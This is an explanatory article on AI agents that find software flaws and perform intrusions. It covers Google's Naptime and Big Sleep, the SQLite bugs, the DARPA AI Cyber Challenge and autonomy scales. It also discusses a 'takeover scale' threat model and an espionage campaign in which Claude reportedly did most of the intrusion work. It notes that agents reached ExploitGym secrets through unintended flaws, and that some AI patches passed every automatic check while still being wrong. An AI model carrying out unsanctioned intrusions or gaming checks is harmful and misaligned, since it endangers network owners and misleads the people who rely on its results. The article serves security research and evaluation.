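# AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and carry out intrusions on their own: the evidence since 2024

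## What counts as an AI system hacking on its own?

In autonomous hacking, an AI system finds flaws in software, or breaks into computers and networks, with little or no human help while it works. Most of these systems combine a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with tools for running programs and reading the results. Software firms use them to find flaws before attackers do. Criminals and state-backed groups have used them to break into other people's networks. Because banks, power grids and governments all run on software, some people who study the risks of AI worry that a sufficiently capable system could use the same skills to gain or keep power over a society.

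Automated hacking was limited before 2024. Researchers had long relied on fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. In 2016 the US defence research agency, DARPA, held a contest between seven cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and patch flaws without human help during their run. A system called Mayhem won (DARPA, 2016), then finished last of fifteen in a contest against human teams, according to lecture slides from the ISSISP summer school. In 2023 language models could barely complete apprentice-level security tasks, according to UK government tests that Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite.

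### Flaws and exploits

Suppose a print shop runs a website where customers upload photographs with captions. Each file lists the length of its caption. The shop's program sets aside memory for a caption of that length, then copies in the whole caption without checking its actual length. Someone uploads a file that lists 20 characters but contains 2,000. The extra text overwrites neighbouring memory and the program crashes. By choosing the extra text carefully, the sender can make the shop's computer run commands of their choice.

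A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, so an unchanged default password counts even if the code is correct. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as a file that makes the computer run commands, while a file that only crashes the program is a proof of concept.

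Heartbleed, a real flaw, came from a similar omission. Servers sent back as much memory as a request claimed to contain, without checking the claim. The flaw went undiscovered in many of the world's systems for nearly two and a half years, until 2014, and DARPA estimates that it left half a million secure servers open to theft. During those years Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't patched. After disclosure it became an n-day, public and patched but still exploitable on every machine whose owner had not updated it. An n-day is often easier to attack because the patch shows where the flaw was.

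A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The catalogue held more than 230,000 entries in 2025, according to the engineers' association IEEE. A severity score called CVSS, from 0 to 10, reflects factors such as how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something for it to work. The print shop's flaw would score high, because anyone on the internet can upload a photograph. The score measures the severity of the flaw, not the damage it has caused. The number of bugs found can also differ from the number of CVEs, because a flaw with no known method of attack normally gets no CVE number, according to the software company Red Hat.

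### From a flaw to an intrusion

Breaking into one machine is usually just the start of an intrusion. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' observed methods, instead lists fourteen goals that attackers pursue. Six of those goals are enough to follow most cases.

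During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information and learns that the print shop runs an old version of the caption program. The crafted photograph then provides initial access, a foothold on one machine. The website's account can read photographs and little else, so the attacker seeks higher permissions, a step called privilege escalation, and finds an administrator's password in a forgotten settings file. The password allows lateral movement to other machines and accounts in the network, until the attacker reaches the customer database and copies it out. The security trade usually calls this data theft exfiltration, the term the security firm CyberArk uses in its list. A careful intruder also arranges persistence early, which means keeping the foothold, for instance through a hidden account that survives both a restart and a patch. Real intrusions also return to earlier steps, since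 every new machine requires more reconnaissance.

Only one step in this story used the missing length check, and most of the others used a password. Finding a flaw, exploiting it and running an operation are three different abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crash shows an attacker can reach a flaw, but not that the attacker could do harm with it. Modern computers shuffle memory addresses, plant guard values that reveal tampering and confine programs in sandboxes. An exploit writer has to chain several partial gains together to get past these defences, which *ExploitGym*, a benchmark for this skill, describes as difficult even for human researchers after decades of study. AI systems have also been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus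 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a later Anthropic model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, they counted 181 working exploits. The gap between the two abilities can close quickly, which is a reason to measure them separately and often.

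An operation requires different skills: keeping track of many machines and passwords, choosing the route most likely to work, and staying unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the stages of an attack differ in cost and skill, and that much AI testing has focused on exploitation, often overlooking reconnaissance, evasion and persistence. A long list of zero-days is therefore weak evidence that a system could run an intrusion. An operator may also need no new flaw, so a system that breaks in through a default password has given little evidence that it could find a zero-day.

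### The agent and its loop

A language model by itself produces only text. An agent is a model that acts in a loop. The model requests an action, a program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, built an early scaffold of this kind called Naptime. It gave the model a browser for source code, a way to run small scripts, a debugger for watching a program as it runs, and a reporting tool. Given the print shop's program, such an agent would read the function that handles captions, hypothesize that nothing compares the two lengths, write a script that produces a file with a false length, run the program on that file, and check the result. If nothing happened, it would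 change the file and try again. If it reported success, a separate controller would test whether the program really crashed.

The loop made a large difference. Given twenty tries at a set of simple memory-overflow puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 out of 1 when it answered directly and 1.00 when it worked inside Naptime, with up to sixteen steps per try. Glazunov and Brand still judged in mid-2024 that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in a researcher's daily work. Scaffolds have since become simpler in at least one respect. Carlini and colleagues put a general coding agent in a container with no internet access, along with the program under test and its source code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

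Security work suits such loops because software can often check whether an attempt succeeded. A memory error crashes the program, and a checking tool records the error precisely. All 112 bugs from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's researchers sent to Firefox turned out to be real. If a successful attack causes no crash, the tester can wait for a callback, a message from the attacked machine to a server the tester controls. The tester can also place a random secret where only a successful intruder could read it, as ExploitGym does, and count the attempts that return it. Because nobody has to judge the model's reasoning, a system can be useful even if it fails a thousand times for each success.

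Such a check can confirm that a system caused a crash or retrieved a secret, but not how it did so. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks but used the intended vulnerability in 157 of them. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of their harder puzzles contained an accidental, much easier crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty tries fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Whole operations are harder to score than bug hunts because a crash or a secret can't show whether a flaw matters to anyone or whether an intruder took the documents worth taking.

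### Four questions about autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows a distinction from robotics between automation, which executes predefined tasks, however quickly, and autonomy, which adapts to situations the designers did not foresee. His scale runs from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (no human needed under any conditions), and he placed the most advanced security tools then available at Levels 3 to 4.

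Ladders like this are common, but their rungs do not match. Level 3 on Mayoral-Vilches's scale still requires a person for unexpected cases. On a general scale that appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI at Level 3 is a co-equal collaborator of the human. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) assigns 39 of 47 attack systems to its own Level 3 and reports that attack systems largely run without human approval, often inside sandboxes. A level number by itself settles little. It also hides which part of the job the person does, and for that, four separate questions serve better:

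- Who chooses the target? Someone who names a company, or a single file, has already made a decision for the AI.
- Who does the technical work, meaning the search for flaws, the writing of exploits and the movement through the network?
- Who approves the action? A person may have to say yes before an exploit runs against a live system or before data leaves it.
- Who checks the result, and separates real findings from false ones?

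The answers together determine a system's degree of autonomy, and a system is often autonomous in one respect but not in another. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, the AI did 80–90% of the work while a human operator stepped in at critical decision points, according to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025). The makers of XBOW, a bug-hunting system, advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them.

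Mayoral-Vilches counts any point at which a person can veto as part of the system, and so concludes that none of the systems is fully autonomous. This strict standard makes sense for a company deciding how far to trust a product, but it seems too coarse as a measure of danger. Someone who reads a bug report the next morning constrains an agent far less than someone who must approve each break-in. A system that has an approver also may not need one, since an attacker willing to accept more mistakes can remove the approval step.

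### Grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is a company's own report. A model's developer can see what users do with it, which outsiders mostly cannot, but the developer also sells the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original source on the espionage campaign, and an outside memo, IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, describes the operation's impact as unknown. There can also be good reasons to withhold details. In April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues had found were still unpatched, so they kept the details secret. For some, they published cryptographic fingerprints of the documents so that outsiders can later check the full text against them.

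Confirmation from the software's maintainers or an attack's victims is better evidence. Maintainers have little reason to spend time patching imaginary flaws, and many have had to sort through false reports from AI tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now receives more reports with confirmed vulnerabilities than it did before AI. But a patch does not show how much of the search a person did.

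An independent test can show whether a system acted on its own, because the tester controls what help it receives. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in April 2026 that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human intervention. Such tests are artificial, and the institute stressed that its result holds for small, weakly defended networks. Some evidence is stronger than a company's own claim but weaker than an independent test. For ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models and gave the transcripts to the researchers who built the benchmark, who verified them.

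### Takeover scale

Takeover scale means cyber capability sufficient, alone or with other means, for an AI to seize lasting control over a society's key institutions. Breaking into a network, even a large one, falls far short of this. An intruder who copies a ministry's files does not gain the power to give the ministry orders. A week-long power cut would be a disaster, but engineers would restore the grid and the same people would run it afterwards. An AI can also be autonomous without having takeover-scale capability. An agent that breaks into a toy network without supervision may be fully autonomous and pose no threat to any government.

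The words "with other means" make the standard easier to meet, because an AI qualifies even if it hacks only to obtain money, computers or compromising secrets and relies on persuasion or human allies for the rest. They also make the capability much harder to test, because a cyber range (a simulated network where testers can safely stage an attack) does not include a parliament, an army or officials who might refuse an order or unplug a cable.

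## What did Google's Big Sleep find?

Big Sleep is an AI agent for finding unknown flaws in software, built by Google's Project Zero and the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind. In 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 Google credited it with finding a second SQLite flaw, which attackers were allegedly about to use. Project Zero published an almost step-by-step account of the first search, but the evidence for the second case is mostly Google's own statements.

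### From Naptime to Big Sleep

The project began in mid-2023 as Naptime, the early scaffold described above. Glazunov and Brand chose the name because they hoped to nap while it did their jobs. They were partly responding to CyberSecEval 2, a Meta paper that introduced a set of tests and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand suspected that the models did poorly because of the test, which gave them a whole source file and required a single crashing input, without letting them reason in writing or run anything. GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect score inside Naptime, which supported their suspicion.

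Weaker models gained much less. On the same puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, apparently because it couldn't reliably chain the tools together. The wording of the task also mattered. The original instructions didn't mention a vulnerability, and when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72. So a low score on a test like this can result from a poor set-up as well as from a weak model.

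Google's researchers had also hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run. In practice this was very inefficient, so they started many separate runs and used the automatic crash check to identify the successful ones.

Still, a puzzle always contains a bug, and the model always knows how its input will reach the program. In a large real program, much of a researcher's work is finding the right place to look, as Glazunov and Brand acknowledged. Big Sleep's method is largely a response to that problem.

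### Starting from an old flaw

The method is variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to one already found. Suppose the print shop's programmers add the missing length check for captions. A researcher who reads that fix might wonder whether the program also checks the length of customers' names. Attackers do this kind of search by hand, and Google Project Zero (2024) noted that attackers kept finding exploitable variants of patched flaws that fuzzing had not caught.

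Variant analysis also suits a language model because the agent starts with a concrete theory instead of an open-ended request to find something wrong. The software developer Simon Willison called this the key insight of the work (Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

For its first extensive test on real software, the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. The agent received a change and the programmer's note explaining it, and had to search the current code for related problems that the change hadn't fixed. It then followed Naptime's loop of guessing, testing and revising until an input made the program fail.

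### The first SQLite flaw

The successful run, which used Google's larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent guessed that the new code might mishandle query conditions and tried to adapt a test that came with the change. The test failed to run because it needed a component missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source code for a built-in substitute, chose one that generates series of numbers, and wrote a query that used it. The query crashed SQLite, though in a different function from the one the agent had been examining.

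SQLite numbers the columns of each table and uses −1 for the row's own identifier. The faulty function did not handle −1, so when a query set a condition on the row identifier, the function calculated a position before the start of a small list in memory and wrote there. Programmers call this a stack buffer underflow, because the list was on the stack, the memory that holds a program's working data.

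The agent's copy of SQLite contained a debugging check that halted the program just before the bad write. An ordinary release omits that check, so it would have continued and overwritten part of an address it was about to use. Project Zero judged this probably exploitable but published no working exploit. The case is therefore evidence about the agent's ability to find flaws, but provides little evidence about its ability to exploit them.

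The agent's explanations were vague until the program crashed. It then traced the cause accurately and wrote a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. Project Zero compared this to the way human researchers start with one idea and end up finding a slightly different bug. The agent's first theory was only loosely right, which also shows how much it depended on running the program.

The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The qualifier "exploitable" matters because Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found a less serious SQLite bug earlier that year. That result prompted Project Zero to choose SQLite for its own test.

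The agent did nearly all the technical work, but people chose SQLite and selected the code changes it would read. It needed no approval for its actions because it was attacking its own copy of the program. The crash confirmed the flaw, and people then reported it. The same-day fix is good outside evidence that the flaw was real. But Project Zero did not say how many changes the agent examined or how many runs failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

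### What the fuzzers missed

Years of fuzzing had not found the flaw, although a single short query triggers it. Project Zero traced the miss to how people had set up the fuzzers. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the software under test. OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, used a harness that left out the number-series component, so it never ran the faulty code. A second harness included an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. A third set-up covered the program that the agent had tested, but few people seemed to use it.

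So the team ran its own comparison, using a well-known fuzzer, AFL, on the right program with starting examples that contained the relevant keywords. AFL found nothing in 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on a single processor core. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't solve the problem either. The fuzzer seemed to find the bug quickly only if someone gave it an example very close to the crashing query. AFL favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helped little here, presumably because harmless queries run the same lines as the crashing one.

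The years of fuzzing that missed the flaw are almost no evidence of what fuzzers can do, since no fuzzer can find a flaw in code it never runs. The 150-hour test is better evidence, but AFL is badly suited to SQL, as Project Zero acknowledged, because most of the inputs it generates are not valid queries. The team also did not report how much computing the agent used, so the costs of the two methods cannot be compared. And the test involved only one flaw, chosen because the agent had already found it. A fair comparison would also count the flaws that a fuzzer finds and the agent misses.

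Project Zero thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. The case does support the narrower claim that an agent can find flaws in places existing fuzzers happen not to cover, which is already useful for software as heavily tested as SQLite.

### The flaw that attackers were said to know about

Google was claiming much more by July 2025, when its president of global affairs wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had since found "multiple" real-world vulnerabilities and was now helping to secure open-source projects. He gave no total but pointed readers to a public list of the disclosed vulnerabilities. Google was still using Big Sleep in 2026, when it named the agent in a post about attackers who use AI. By then other systems were reporting far more flaws.

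Walker's main example was CVE-2025-6965, another memory error in SQLite. A database query can include sums, counts and similar totals, known as aggregate terms. In the faulty versions, a query could have more of these terms than there were columns available, and the program could then read past the end of a list. According to the SQLite advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025), an attacker would need to be able to insert their own SQL commands. The flaw is therefore most dangerous in programs that run queries from untrusted users.

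Walker wrote that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were about to use it. According to a Google spokesperson cited in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the company's threat intelligence analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day but couldn't tell which vulnerability was involved. They passed the limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

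This search was very different from the one in 2024 because human analysts already had reason to think that a flaw existed. It is unclear how much they had narrowed the search, which matters because finding a flaw is much easier in one suspicious function than in the whole of SQLite. Joyce (2025), writing in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* as head of Google Threat Intelligence, said that a person in the agent's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. That suggests the agent compared versions, which would fit its earlier method, but Google released no record of the run.

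The official record also gives the agent less credit than the announcement did. Walker wrote that the agent had discovered the flaw, but the catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google supplied that entry. Crediting a person may just be convention, but joint work fits the spokesperson's account better than a discovery by the agent alone.

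### "Critical", or 7.2?

Walker and Joyce both called the vulnerability critical, but Google submitted a score of 7.2 out of 10 with the catalogue entry. That is in the "high" band, below the 9.0 needed for "critical". In its scoring, Google assumed that an attack would be complex and that the attacker would already have some privileges on the system.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29558* (2025), an entry in a security firm's database, rates the same flaw higher, at 9.8, under an older version of the scoring system. That score assumes a simple attack by someone with no privileges. Both these assumptions and Google's can be reasonable, because SQLite runs inside other programs and the danger depends on what those programs let strangers do. Google may also have used "critical" to mean urgent, since a vulnerability that attackers are about to use deserves a quick patch at almost any score.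 But the word does not match the formal rating in Google's own entry.

### Did an AI foil an attack?

Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild". That is true only if attackers knew about the flaw and intended to use it, Big Sleep made a real difference to finding it, and the patch arrived in time.

The flaw and the patch are easy to confirm. SQLite's developers fixed the code on 27 June 2025 and released the corrected version, 3.50.2, the next day. The central part of the claim, that attackers knew about the flaw and planned to use it, rests on the weakest grade of evidence, a company's report about its own product. Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what traces its analysts had found, and SecurityWeek noted at the time that no other details were available. Such secrecy is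 normal in this work, since publishing the traces could show attackers how Google had spotted them.

Later events complicate the claim that Google "cut off" the attack. In June 2026 Google warned in its Android bulletin that attackers might be exploiting another flaw, CVE-2025-48595, in limited, targeted attacks, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Android security advisory* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), a post by a developer who had worked on the SQLite fix for Android, calls it an "identical twin" of CVE-2025-6965.

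Two sources offer some support for this. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, stated that SQLite 3.44.5 had contained the fix for the Android flaw since July 2025. Halting Problems' *Android Framework CVE-2025-48595* (2026), an unsigned analysis and so a weaker source, also links Android's public patch to that version. The match is plausible but not certain, because updating to a new version can bring in several fixes at once. CISA's April 2026 note on the original CVE number recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation.

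If the two numbers refer to one flaw, somebody may well have exploited the vulnerability whose use Google said it had prevented. None of these accounts gives a date for the exploitation. It could have happened before the June 2025 fix, in which case Google was too late for at least some victims, or afterwards, on phones that had not received the patch. Different attackers could also have been responsible, so Google may still have stopped the operation it was watching. "Foiled" seems too strong for the public evidence. It is safer to say that Google's analysts and an AI agent together found a flaw that Google believed attackers were preparing to use, and that SQLite's developers then fixed it.

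The Android case also shows that finding a flaw quickly helps little if the patch is slow to reach users. Divested counted 339 days between SQLite's fix and its public release for Android, and phone makers then needed more time to send it to their users. Google had given those manufacturers an early copy in late September 2025, and they were free to ship it immediately. GrapheneOS complained that such long delays make no sense when language models help people find and exploit flaws so quickly, and that capable attackers can get the patches as soon as manufacturers do. GrapheneOS had shipped the fix to users of its early-patch channel in September, eight months before the general Android release.

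## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge measure?

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, measured how well AI systems could find and fix software flaws, but did not require them to break into anything. The organisers planted a known number of flaws in real software, so they could calculate a success rate, which Google did not publish for Big Sleep. In the final, seven systems that combined language models with older tools together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, with no human help during the run.

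### How the contest worked

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records for *SoK*, the main account of the final. Some of them are from several of the competing teams, including the winner, and others are from Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so they know the contest well but have a stake in its reputation.

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers built 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Some challenges covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. Most of the planted flaws were new imitations of old ones, so that a model could not have memorised them. Every scored challenge came with at least one fuzzing harness.

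Suppose one of the planted flaws was the print shop's missing length check. A system could earn up to 2 points for a "proof of vulnerability", in this case a photograph that crashed the program, and up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. It could earn up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a code checker's warning about the flaw was genuine, and up to 7 more for linking all three answers, but it lost points for a wrong link. Late answers earned as little as half the points. A team that submitted too many wrong answers lost part of its score. This penalty was small at first, and a team that was wrong half the time lost 6%.

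The organisers chose the targets and checked the results, while the systems did all the technical work. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm whose system came second. Because the test was independent, it is stronger evidence of autonomy than a company's own report. However, people did a great deal of work on the systems beforehand. The teams had three unscored rehearsals to find faults. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, said in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that his team was still fixing a serious fault six hours before the deadline.

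### From the semifinal to the final

The semifinal, in August 2024, used five projects, including the Linux kernel and SQLite. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems took part and together found 22 planted flaws. Carney, the contest's programme manager, put the total number of planted flaws at 59 in the award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
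|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The systems clearly improved, but the conditions also changed. In the semifinal they ran in a tightly restricted environment, and a patch counted only if the same system had first proved the flaw existed. In the final, the teams ran their systems on their own cloud machines, and the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. The teams also had another year to prepare and newer models. It is hard to say how much each of these changes contributed to the rise from 37% to 86%.

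The 86% is also the combined score of seven systems. Trail of Bits reported that its own system found 28 flaws, which is at most 44% of the planted total. Someone who downloads one of these programs should expect a result closer to 44% than to 86%.

### 70 flaws or 63?

Reports from the award ceremony give lower percentages for the same results. Carney's slides gave a total of 70 planted flaws, of which the teams had found 77% and patched 61%. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, repeated those figures. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68% without changing the number of flaws found or patched. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) attributes the correction to a further review by the contest's administrator, but doesn't explain the original mistake. DARPA's podcast was still using 70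 in late September.

A likely explanation is that the first total included challenges that did not count. Carney listed 53 challenges from 28 projects, while Zhang and colleagues count 48 from 24 because they leave out five that had no harness and earned no points. If those five contained seven planted flaws, that would explain the difference between the totals, but neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm this.

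The corrected page still mistakenly states that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 they found.

DARPA probably counted the same code several times in its figure of 54 million lines. Zhang and colleagues counted about 9.6 million lines across the 24 projects, excluding comments and blank lines. Wireshark alone has 4.9 million and appeared in seven challenges.

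### Planted flaws and real ones

The great advantage of planted flaws is that evaluators can calculate a success rate, because they know how many flaws they planted. The number of flaws already in real software is unknown, so nobody can say what share of them a system has missed.

But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one. In challenges based on a recent change to the code, the changes that hid a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. The organisers also made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, because they wanted to test patching. A few flaws were artificial backdoors that contained the word "flag", as in hacking games, and a system could fix them by deleting them. The harness also directed systems to the right code. In the SQLite case, fuzzers missed a flaw because nobody had done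 this.

The real flaws are better evidence that the systems can do useful work. DARPA counted 18 that the teams found, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and every team found at least one. The maintainers of systemd, one of the C projects, had independently found and patched one of these flaws, which is good evidence that it was real. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, and don't explain why their count of flaws is higher than DARPA's. Later analysis may have found some of the extra flaws.

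All 11 patches that DARPA counted for real flaws were for Java, and three came without a proof of vulnerability. None of the six real flaws in C got a patch, although DARPA reported similar success in both languages on the planted flaws. Six cases are too few to establish a weakness in C, but they are a reason not to assume that the 68% would carry over to real software. Details of the real flaws were under embargo while the maintainers worked on fixes, so the count alone can't show how serious they were.

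### What did $152 buy?

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per successful task. A heading in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* wrongly called this "$152 Per Fix". According to Carney's slides, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement about a warning or a set of linked answers.

The seven teams spent $359,000 during the final, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, that implies about 2,360 successes, although there were only 63 planted flaws. The number of successes could exceed the number of flaws because each team could score several times on the same flaw. Repeated answers may also have inflated the total. According to Zhang and colleagues, the last-placed system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. If DARPA counted all of those, they make up about half of the successes.

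The same $359,000 works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws found, and about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched. One user would pay less than this, because the seven systems were repeating each other's work. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28 flaws, or about $1,400 each. That is nine times the advertised figure, though still cheap compared with a specialist's time.

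None of these sums include the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million to spend in the year before the final, and the $14 million total is about 39 times the cost of the run. The owners can reuse the systems, so the building cost per project would fall with each further project, but they would still have to pay people to write harnesses, review patches and report the flaws. DARPA compared its figure with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, but a bounty pays for a new flaw in real software, which is worth much more than a correct verdict on a warning.

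### Fuzzing and language models

All seven systems used fuzzing. They differed in how much they left to the language models, and the top three made quite different choices.

| Team | How it looked for flaws | Models | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many fuzzers and model-based agents in parallel, sharing their results | $29,400 | $73,900 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed procedures built around fuzzers, with models filling the gaps | $21,100 | $18,500 | 219.4 |
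| Theori | Agents that listed suspected bugs and tried to trigger them, with some fuzzing | $11,500 | $20,300 | 210.7 |

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, included almost any technique that found something the others missed. It ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. Trail of Bits broke the job into small, well-defined steps and avoided expensive reasoning models because it judged that a mid-priced model could handle each step. Its system, Buttercup, had models write test inputs for ordinary fuzzers to build on. Theori gave the models the most freedom. Its agents started with possible bugs flagged by models and a code checker, ranked them by the model's confidence, then got the program to run the suspicious line and tried to make it fail there. Yet Theori spent the least of the three on models, so spending is a poor guide to how much a system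 depends on them.

To see what the models added, Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with plain fuzzing on many processors. The finalists found 54 planted flaws, including 22 that this fuzzing did not find, which suggests that fuzzing alone could have found the other 32. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the systems were given a recent code change to examine, much as Google had done with Big Sleep. The models also helped where an input had to follow a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or survive compression before reaching the faulty code. Random changes to a file rarely produce such inputs. Every team that used models for this had them write small programs to generate the inputs, instead of having them write the inputs directly.

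The scores for finding flaws show a similar pattern. The leaders in C were Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, a team that relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models. The leaders in Java were Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a team that did little beyond basic fuzzing and relied on models for the rest. Fourteen of the 22 flaws that fuzzing missed were in Java. Breakdowns distorted the scores, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with fuzzers finding memory errors cheaply and models producing inputs that require some understanding of the code.

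The fuzzers and the models both failed on some flaws. For two in curl, building the input required encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. In a PDF library, an easily triggered infinite loop kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach deeper flaws.

### What decided the scores

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, so it doesn't show how much better Team Atlanta's system was at security. That system, Atlantis, kept working throughout the final, while Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's system gained few points after the middle. The most likely cause is Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, enough to crash a system that managed its disks badly. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its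 patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its answers. Atlantis also failed, without warning, on every challenge from one Java project.

Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that balancing innovation with stability had been its greatest challenge. The scores probably understate what the systems could find, as Carney also argued, because a full disk is easier to fix than a lack of ability. But the competition also tested whether the systems could work unattended for six days, and most of the finalists had serious trouble with that.

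Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before accuracy penalties, but only 31.7% of its patches were correct, and the penalty left it 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which took second place.

Patching was the weakest part of the results. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's flaws to two general patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Manual review found that 38% to 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two best-placed teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. At that rate, a maintainer would still have to read every patch before accepting it, because no test as simple as a crash shows that a repair is right.

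### What happened to the systems

The finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes, and all seven had done so by late September 2025. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered each team up to $200,000 more, in $10,000 increments, for applying its system to critical software.

The published code was hard to use because the systems were built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which few volunteer maintainers have. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, and the OSS-CRS project is trying to make the finalists' systems easier to run and combine.

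Adoption seems to have been slow. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure, and that getting permission was the biggest obstacle. The biggest success the site reported was a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said it had fixed many, but this is a participant's account without a published count.

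### Why finding and fixing is not breaking in

A proof of vulnerability in this contest only had to make a program crash or misbehave, so the systems never had to write a working exploit. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, notes that systems in DARPA's 2016 contest also had to exploit the flaws they found, although in simplified programs made for that contest.

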